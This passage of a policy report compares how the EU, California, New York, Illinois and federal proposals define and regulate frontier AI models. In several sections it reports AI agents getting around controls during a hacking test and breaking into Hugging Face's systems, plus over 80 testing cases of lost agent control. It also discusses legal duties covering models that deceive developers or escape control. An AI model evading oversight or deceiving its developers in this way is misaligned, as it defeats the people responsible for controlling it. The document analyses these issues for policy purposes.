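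Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, with almost no growth in that number up to 2028.

These forecasts count training runs, not the cases a European regulator would handle. There would be fewer cases if some models never reached the European market, and more if the rules also covered companies that modify a model. But if the threshold stays fixed, the regulator will have less time for each model, including the few at the frontier, unless its staff grows as fast as the number of models above the threshold.

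### Testing for capability

A capability test measures something much closer to the danger than training compute is. It would also keep working as training became cheaper, because a model that could help build a weapon would fail the test no matter how little compute was used to train it. The California report compares such tests to the US limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check directly.

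Alongside its compute threshold, Executive Order 14110 included a broad definition covering models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for example by making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Two evaluators could disagree about what "substantially" means, but they are less likely to disagree about whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

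Besides missing some abilities, tests can create a bad incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding danger brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. A duty to test that applies to every large developer, whatever the results, would remove much of that incentive.

Which models a law covers depends heavily on how it combines its tests, as two versions of California's SB 1047 show. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test was meant to cover dangerous models that needed less compute in later years. The final version dropped that test and covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The cost test was meant to exclude cheaper models.

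*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a less common option, defining frontier models by how little is known about them. American chemicals law takes a similar approach. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that companies have already made in the country, and any other substance counts as new and needs permission. An AI model could leave the frontier category once regulators understood it well. This fits the aim of investigating unfamiliar models, but someone would still have to decide when a model had become familiar, and a well-understood model can still be dangerous.

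### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start by identifying the developer, based on its spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company can therefore tell whether it is covered before it trains a model. They present the $1 billion figure as an illustration. They estimate that the United States has five to ten firms at the frontier. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office.

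Companies also change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine, by contrast, takes years to develop and changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product.

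Some dangers do not come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a developer's security, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. A weak model that has dangerous biological data could be more harmful when combined with a strong one that lacks it. Rules about individual models would not deal with these dangers well, but a rule about the developer could require it to manage them.

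The approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models and connect them to other software, so a law that required a report on every new model would have to define how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities and precautions in all their systems, and file an extra report before any decision likely to increase capability or danger substantially.

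A company could try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Courts and regulators already handle this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and employment law by treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an attempt would be obvious because so few companies can work at the frontier.

A small firm with a dangerous model is a much bigger problem. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million at an optimistic 2024 rental price. At that price, the final training run of the 37-billion-parameter model would cost about $2.3 million in computing. Staff and failed experiments would add a great deal, but even a hundred times the computing cost would be far below $1 billion. If the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, neither the spending threshold nor either compute threshold would cover it.

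Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their entity-based rule may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to firms behind the frontier. They suggest a separate rule if there are only a few such firms, and heavy investment in society's defences if there are many, but admit they have no very good answer. They still want rules for the largest developers, because those developers' newest systems would pose risks that nobody had studied. That is a good reason to have an entity-based rule, but not to rely on it alone.

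A law can also combine the two approaches by regulating a developer's whole company once it has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Such a law would cover the company's security and staff procedures, but it would still have all the difficulties of counting compute.

### Designation and the California report

Designation lets a regulator include a model that the other tests miss. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, data, test results and number of users. Having 10,000 registered business users in the EU is one sign of a wide reach. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a model.

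An official with the power to designate models could have brought DeepSeek-R1 or a small firm's pathogen model under the law, but only after someone had noticed the model. If the developer had already published the parameters, designation would come too late to prevent copying. Designation is also less predictable for companies, which cannot calculate in advance what an official will decide. Caputo suspects that in practice regulators rely on knowing who the few leading developers are, and so would struggle if there were many more leading developers.

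The California report, which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, favours no single test. It advises lawmakers to start with the purpose of a rule and choose a threshold to match. A rule meant to protect start-ups could exempt firms with few employees or little revenue, while one aimed at misuse could depend on tests for dangerous abilities. The report then advises lawmakers to consider when the figure used for the threshold becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied, and many did nothing.

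The report agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as an initial filter, and advises against using it alone. It considers risk tests and measures of real-world impact promising but not yet practical, because experts still disagree about which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it.

The report is more sceptical of thresholds based on the developer. A headcount threshold would miss influential companies with small staffs and might include a huge retailer that was only trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal counts only spending on advanced AI, so it would exclude the retailer and catch some of those small companies. It does not fully address the report's warning that a small company can build a highly influential model, as the report says DeepSeek did.

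### Who may move the line

These numbers will all go out of date. The California report therefore recommends that lawmakers include a way to change the measure as well as its value. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation. Such updates are harder to make under American law, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains.

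A definition in a statute is hard to challenge in court, but changing it takes another statute. An agency can change its own regulation more easily, and it usually has more technical staff than a legislature. Congress can combine the two by writing a general definition and telling an agency to fill in the details. SB 1047 would have done this only in part. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but the $100 million cost figure was fixed in the bill.

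American export controls on supercomputers show how a technical definition can become outdated. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by how many million operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped making sense, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

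Even an agency with clear authority usually has to publish a proposed change, invite comments, respond to them and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule. Getting from proposal to final rule can take several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a compute threshold that fits that ability when proposed will be nine times too high when it takes effect two years later.

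Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the procedure for a particular law. Faster changes would leave less time for outsiders to point out mistakes, which matters when the subject is this technical.

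The agency must also persuade the courts that it has the authority to decide. Until 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide the meaning themselves. The institute's paper gives the example of a dispute over whether a motor of up to three horsepower is a "small electric motor". The Department of Energy won in 2011 because the court deferred to its definition, but it would have a weaker case today. An agency that updated the meaning of "frontier model" without explicit permission from Congress could have a similarly weak case.

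Letting an agency change a compute threshold may not be enough to keep a law's definition of frontier models up to date. Suppose Congress requires licences for frontier models and tells an agency to update the "technical conditions" that define them. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of AI reaches the same abilities with very little compute. If the agency then switches to a capability test, a company could challenge the switch under the major questions doctrine, which says that courts expect clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress could reduce that risk by stating from the start that the agency may replace compute with another measure. But this would give unelected officials more control over who needs a licence, and Congress would probably have to give them clearer instructions on how to use it.

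## How existing laws grade duties by model, developer and use

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with special duties for advanced AI models, and these laws can treat the same product very differently. Three cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a hospital buys a program that predicts which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the second, a firm with $50 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it as an open-weight download. In the third, a developer with billions of dollars in revenue trains a top model with more than 10^26 FLOP but uses it only in-house, for example to write code and run experiments.

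| Law or policy | Sepsis predictor | Open-weight model | In-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, with duties for the maker and the hospital from August 2027 at the earliest | Top tier for general-purpose models | Mostly outside the Act |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No duties | No duties | Safety framework, regular risk summaries, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No duties | No duties | Much like California, plus registration |
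| Illinois's 2026 Act, in stages from January 2027 | No duties | No duties | Much like New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No duties | No duties | Voluntary government access before any release |

Other laws, such as those on medical devices, can still apply where the table shows no duties. The laws differ most on the open-weight model. Its training compute alone puts it in the EU's top tier. In the three American states, it falls below the compute threshold, and its developer earns only a tenth of the revenue that would make it a large developer. The states regulate the in-house model because of its size and its developer's revenue, while most EU duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market.

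### Grading by use in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and safety-critical products. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly needed a notice that AI was involved, and the draft added no duties for most other software, such as spam filters. The final Act keeps this structure.

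The sepsis predictor is high-risk because it is medical software that normally needs approval from an outside body. Its maker will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design it so that staff can oversee it. The hospital will have to follow the instructions, assign trained people to supervise the program and watch for problems. These duties do not depend on how much compute was used to train the program. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. Until then, Europe's ordinary rules on medical devices apply.

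### Why general-purpose models did not fit the draft

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act classified a system by its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider specified. A sepsis predictor has one intended purpose, but a model that can write poems, contracts and code has thousands, or none. Its developer could have avoided almost all duties by saying that the model was not meant for any high-risk use. A small company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to meet all the high-risk duties without the training data or technical knowledge to do so. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the problem urgent.

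In 2023 the EU's institutions and governments disagreed about whether to cover all foundation models, some of them or none. In June the European Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model. Spain, which chaired the member states' negotiations in the second half of the year, explored heavier duties for the most capable ones. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules on foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate applications, and they wanted model developers to follow codes of conduct. France and Germany hoped that their own young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would catch up with American rivals.

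Parliament had a good argument in the hiring example, since a small company cannot repair a fault deep inside someone else's model. But duties on every model would also have applied to many developers whose models posed no severe risk. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for a few.

The governments that wanted no binding rules also got part of what they asked for. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the Act words the heavier duties broadly. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission that it does so in another way.

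### The two European tiers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidance treats about 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence can skip the documentation duties but not the copyright policy or the summary.

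The upper tier of the EU AI Act is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Signatories of the Code of Practice agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. CSIS lists the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

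The open-weight model in the example was trained with three times the threshold amount of compute. Its developer therefore loses the exemption for open models and has to notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

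Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties. It can demand information, test a model, order its withdrawal and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the firm with $50 million in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, about a third of its annual revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would probably impose a much smaller one.

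Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the Act's rules generally do not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could therefore fall outside the Act, because the model that carried out most of the break-in had never been released.

The extent of this gap is uncertain. The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model which writes the code for a company's commercial products is essential to them. Developers that have signed the Code may also have already told the Commission something about such models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026)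 counts the Code among the regimes that require private reports on internal use. A developer that has not signed the Code and never releases the model has to report much less.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature wrote the first American law of this kind, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. New York and Illinois copied much of its wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in fine-tuning and other later stages. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained such a model, or begun to, and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year together with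 their affiliates.

The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition leaves a gap, because a billion-dollar cyberattack might fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed the model.

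A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and secures its models against theft. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. The laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

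| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, final version in March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
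| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the system. In both states, a developer that fails to register can owe $1,000 a day, according to the law firm Davis Polk (New York) and the National Law Review (Illinois).

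None of these laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill only requires developers to disclose "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to follow the framework but also to commit to less in it.

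The Illinois audit partly shares this weakness. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and has adequate internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe. Still, an outsider with technical expertise and no financial stake in the company will compare its promises with its conduct, and the public will see a redacted version of the report.

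The penalties are small compared with the companies' revenue. For a developer that earns $10 billion a year, a $3 million penalty is 0.03% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million. A state could penalise several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. But a company could still rationally decide that releasing a valuable model on time was worth the money.

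If the $50 million firm trained its next model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would become a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report critical incidents. But the civil penalties in the three laws apply only to large developers, so the states would have few direct ways to enforce these duties.

The state laws go further than the EU's on the in-house model. Its developer doesn't have to publish a report on the model unless someone outside the company gets access. But the developer's safety framework must cover internal use, including the danger that the model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule on its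 own, but New York has to agree to the change.

The public cannot see these summaries, and the laws give little guidance on what they should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on a model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards around it and who is responsible for them. Without such a standard, one company's report could be far less useful than another's and still comply. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a model run on servers in Texas for staff in California could fall outside it.

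It is hard to say which companies the laws cover. Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026 showed only three models above 10^26 FLOP, and CSIS concluded from them that SB 53 would in practice cover xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic made none of the three, but it already has a compliance framework whose deadlines for changes closely follow the law's wording. The estimates may have missed Anthropic's models.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer their models everywhere in the country. This is probably true of the duties the laws share, since a company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, but neither state had enacted one when CSIS made its comparison in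 mid-2026.

### Early evidence on SB 53

California's law has been in force for less than a year. The state is due to issue its first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers, and its first official advice on whether to change the thresholds, in January 2027. The best evidence so far comes from outside the government.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would not learn about 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts as enough.

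Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Companies did not clearly disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. These figures might exaggerate the decline, because Zhu counted a change that partly strengthened and partly weakened a commitment as a weakening, and new commitments could make up for some of those weakened or removed. A Claude model did the first round of coding, although its developer, Anthropic, was one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, but no second person coded them independently.

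The study identifies a flaw in the design of SB 53, though it is not a before-and-after test of the law, since some of the revisions are older than the law. California requires a company to justify a material change, but not to list everything it changed. A company could therefore give a sensible general reason for a new version without mentioning each promise it had dropped. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list the changes, which would take little effort because any company can compare two versions of its own document.

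SB 53 requires a report if an incident causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the known damage from the Hugging Face break-in was far less serious. A company also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around controls during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the company had to report the break-in.

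Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) warned in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that this high bar might leave governments with too little information. OpenAI itself asked for a broader law in August 2026. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

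California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Both rely on general law that long predates SB 53. The complaint says OpenAI reported more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says the company has left detailed questions unanswered. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

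The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and obey new restrictions. The state may be using the older laws partly to seek those broader remedies, and partly because it had little to enforce under SB 53 against unsafe testing.

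SB 53 has therefore made companies' promises easier to enforce, but there is no good evidence yet that it has made their models safer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law a critical first step and recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for such fast-changing technology. California's government already wants more than transparency, and on 18 November it proposed legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight and emergency powers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

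### Federal control without a licensing law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states from passing their own. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. The administration became more concerned about frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of a process to ensure that such models reached the public only after they had "been proven safe".

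The executive order that followed in June was much milder. It created a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government up to 30 days' access to their top models before release. It also states that it creates no licensing requirement. The government's testing body, CAISI, had meanwhile added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

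The government took much stronger action on 12 June, when it used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Online services rarely know their users' citizenship, so it would have been hard to obey the order while keeping the models available to Americans. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as "de facto" licensing. American developers do not legally need a licence to release a model. But the government kept a leading company's best models off the market for almost three weeks, which gives developers a strong reason to seek approval first. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

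This arrangement has some advantages over a formal law, since the government can act within days and does not need to define a frontier model in advance. But a good licensing law would set the standard companies had to meet, a deadline for decisions and a process for appeals. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike, or whether they stop models for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

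The administration has since asked more of developers. In the autumn the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with the president committing them to "robust internal controls". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence") gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies comply, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

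### Four proposals for a federal law

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would give federal control of frontier models a legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

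| Proposal | Who examines the models | How the government could stop one | Effect on state laws | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Regulator can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval before release | Keeps stronger ones | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
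| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Keeps stronger ones | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge can halt a model at the department's request | Overrides some | Private draft that Anthropic has said it will revise |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what the administration already does, but would turn it into a formal licensing system. The FRONTIER Act gives developers and evaluators the most discretion to decide what is safe enough. That makes it easier to update as the science changes, but could leave the regulator without a clear standard to cite when it wants to stop a model.

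Hashim and colleagues welcome all three bills but consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so it would cover the in-house model in the example. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended, as happened when agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, and require humans to keep a meaningful role in AI research. The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once, but the Act's main drawback is that most of the other measures would take 18 months. By then open-weight models could well have caught up with the models that prompted the law.

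Anthropic's draft would give the government much less power. According to Baker Botts, a judge could halt a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for the order, and other agencies could not suspend the model. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary decisions and might prevent a repeat of the action that took Anthropic's own models off the market in June.

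Anthropic's plan to override some state laws provoked a backlash from safety advocates. The Next Web reported in October that the company called the plan's wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The plan's effect would depend on what replaced the state laws. A single federal deadline for incident reports would save companies work with little loss to the public, but replacing Illinois's audit with a weaker federal review would reduce outside scrutiny.

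Any of these proposals that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help the three bills. But the president could veto them, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor so far.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this accusation about a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026. The plan included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. The suspicion is that a rich company welcomes such rules because its smaller rivals cannot afford them.

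The state laws give little support to this version of the charge, because they place almost no duties on small rivals. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and they set the thresholds accordingly. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue has more reason to complain. If a framework, reports and an audit cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1% of its revenue, but only 0.01% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Even 1% is unlikely to stop a company that can afford a frontier training run.

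The charge is more persuasive against rules that ignore a developer's size. Under the AI Act, the firm with $50 million in revenue has the same basic duties as Google for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A licensing system could also favour established companies, because they can afford specialist staff and survive delays that would bankrupt a start-up. Anthropic's proposal would exempt small firms, because the framework behind it covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. A well-funded newcomer could still reach the spending threshold before it had many customers.

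There is better evidence that companies can also capture a law by keeping it weak. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from SB 53 and, after fierce opposition, from New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut the act's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. These changes may have been sensible compromises, since the rules were untested and few qualified auditors existed, but they still made the laws cheaper for the largest developers.

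The same small group of specialists often advises governments, studies the laws and works for the companies. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. This overlap makes independent audits and publicly funded expertise more important, though it does not show that their advice was biased. Governments need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have few other places to work.

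The state laws impose these duties only on the largest firms, which is a good reply to the claim that the laws shut out small competitors. But it doesn't address the claim that the largest firms helped to keep their own duties light. The main evidence against that claim is that Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped.

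## Regulating uses, and the harms a frontier focus leaves out

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not cover hospital programs that predict sepsis, or software that rejects job applicants or reduces someone's care. Protection against harm from those products has to come mainly from application rules, which govern a use or sector regardless of the underlying model. Many of these rules are older than AI, and some people think regulation should rely mainly on them.

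### How application rules work

An application rule governs a particular use, such as diagnosing a disease or deciding who gets a loan. It places duties on whoever sells or operates a product for that use, and the regulator judges the product by how well it does that job. Medical-device approval, the United Kingdom's 2023 plan for AI and Colorado's AI Act of 2024 apply this method differently.

| | Who holds the duty | What they must check | Who enforces it |
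|---|---|---|---|
| US medical-device approval | Mainly the manufacturer | Safety and effectiveness for the stated use | The FDA |
| UK plan of 2023 | Whoever existing law covers | What that law requires, read in the light of five principles | Existing regulators |
| Colorado's act, as passed | The developer and the organisation using the system | Risk of discrimination in important decisions | The state's attorney general |

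The manufacturer of AI software that reads medical scans tells the FDA what the device is for and which patients it suits, then supplies evidence about that use. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer has to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Legislators designed this system for products that stay the same, but a model can change every time its developer retrains it. Since late 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be good enough. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This works for a scan reader because its task and measure of success stay the same, but it would not suit a general-purpose model that might gain an ability nobody had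 planned.

In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government decided against a general AI law or a single AI regulator. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software, and the financial regulator with loan scoring. The principles had no legal force, so regulators could act only under their existing powers.

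The arrangement stayed in place after the government that designed it lost power. Labour promised after its election in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not done so by early 2026. In 2025 Parliament changed one of the existing laws to let organisations make more decisions entirely by computer, with safeguards such as a right to human review. Regulators have also begun to deal with general-purpose models in their own sectors. The National reports that in autumn 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for rigorous testing of models before and after deployment. He did not think regulation was the right place to start, though a more formal framework might follow. The Bank can examine how a lender uses a model, but it has much less influence over how an American company trains one.

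As passed, Colorado's AI act covered AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give their customers the information needed to assess the system. Most organisations that used such a system had to assess its effects every year, tell people about it and explain decisions that went against them. A rejected applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, to a human if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the applicant could not sue under it.

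When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in 2024, he urged legislators to revise it. In August 2025, after complaints about its cost, they postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. So even a rule with a fairly clear purpose can meet strong opposition when it applies to thousands of ordinary employers, lenders and landlords.

### Where application rules work and where they fail

Loan scoring is close to the ideal case for an application rule because the use is known, the bank is easy to find and the harm can be measured. Suppose a bank's software approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 450 of 1,000 from another, though their incomes, debts and payment records are similar. A regulator can find this gap in the bank's records, ask for an explanation and order the bank to correct the software. The regulator doesn't need to know how much compute was used to train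 the model, or even whether the bank used AI.

Regulating uses works less well for uses that legislators did not foresee. Lists of high-risk uses tend to include hiring and credit because people have worried about those for decades. Role-playing chatbots are a newer concern. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* describes the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used a Character.AI chatbot heavily before he died by suicide. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit in January 2026. Legislators can add such chatbots to a list, but probably only after the harm is visible.

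A longer list of regulated uses would not fully solve the problem, because the danger often depends on the circumstances. The Conversation's *Australia plans to regulate 'high-risk' AI* compares AI tools to knitting needles, which are harmless in a living room but worry security staff at an airport. A general-purpose chatbot can help someone with a recipe and then, in the same conversation, discuss whether they should stop taking a medicine. The developer did not choose the second use, and there is no clinic or pharmacy involved for a health regulator to inspect.

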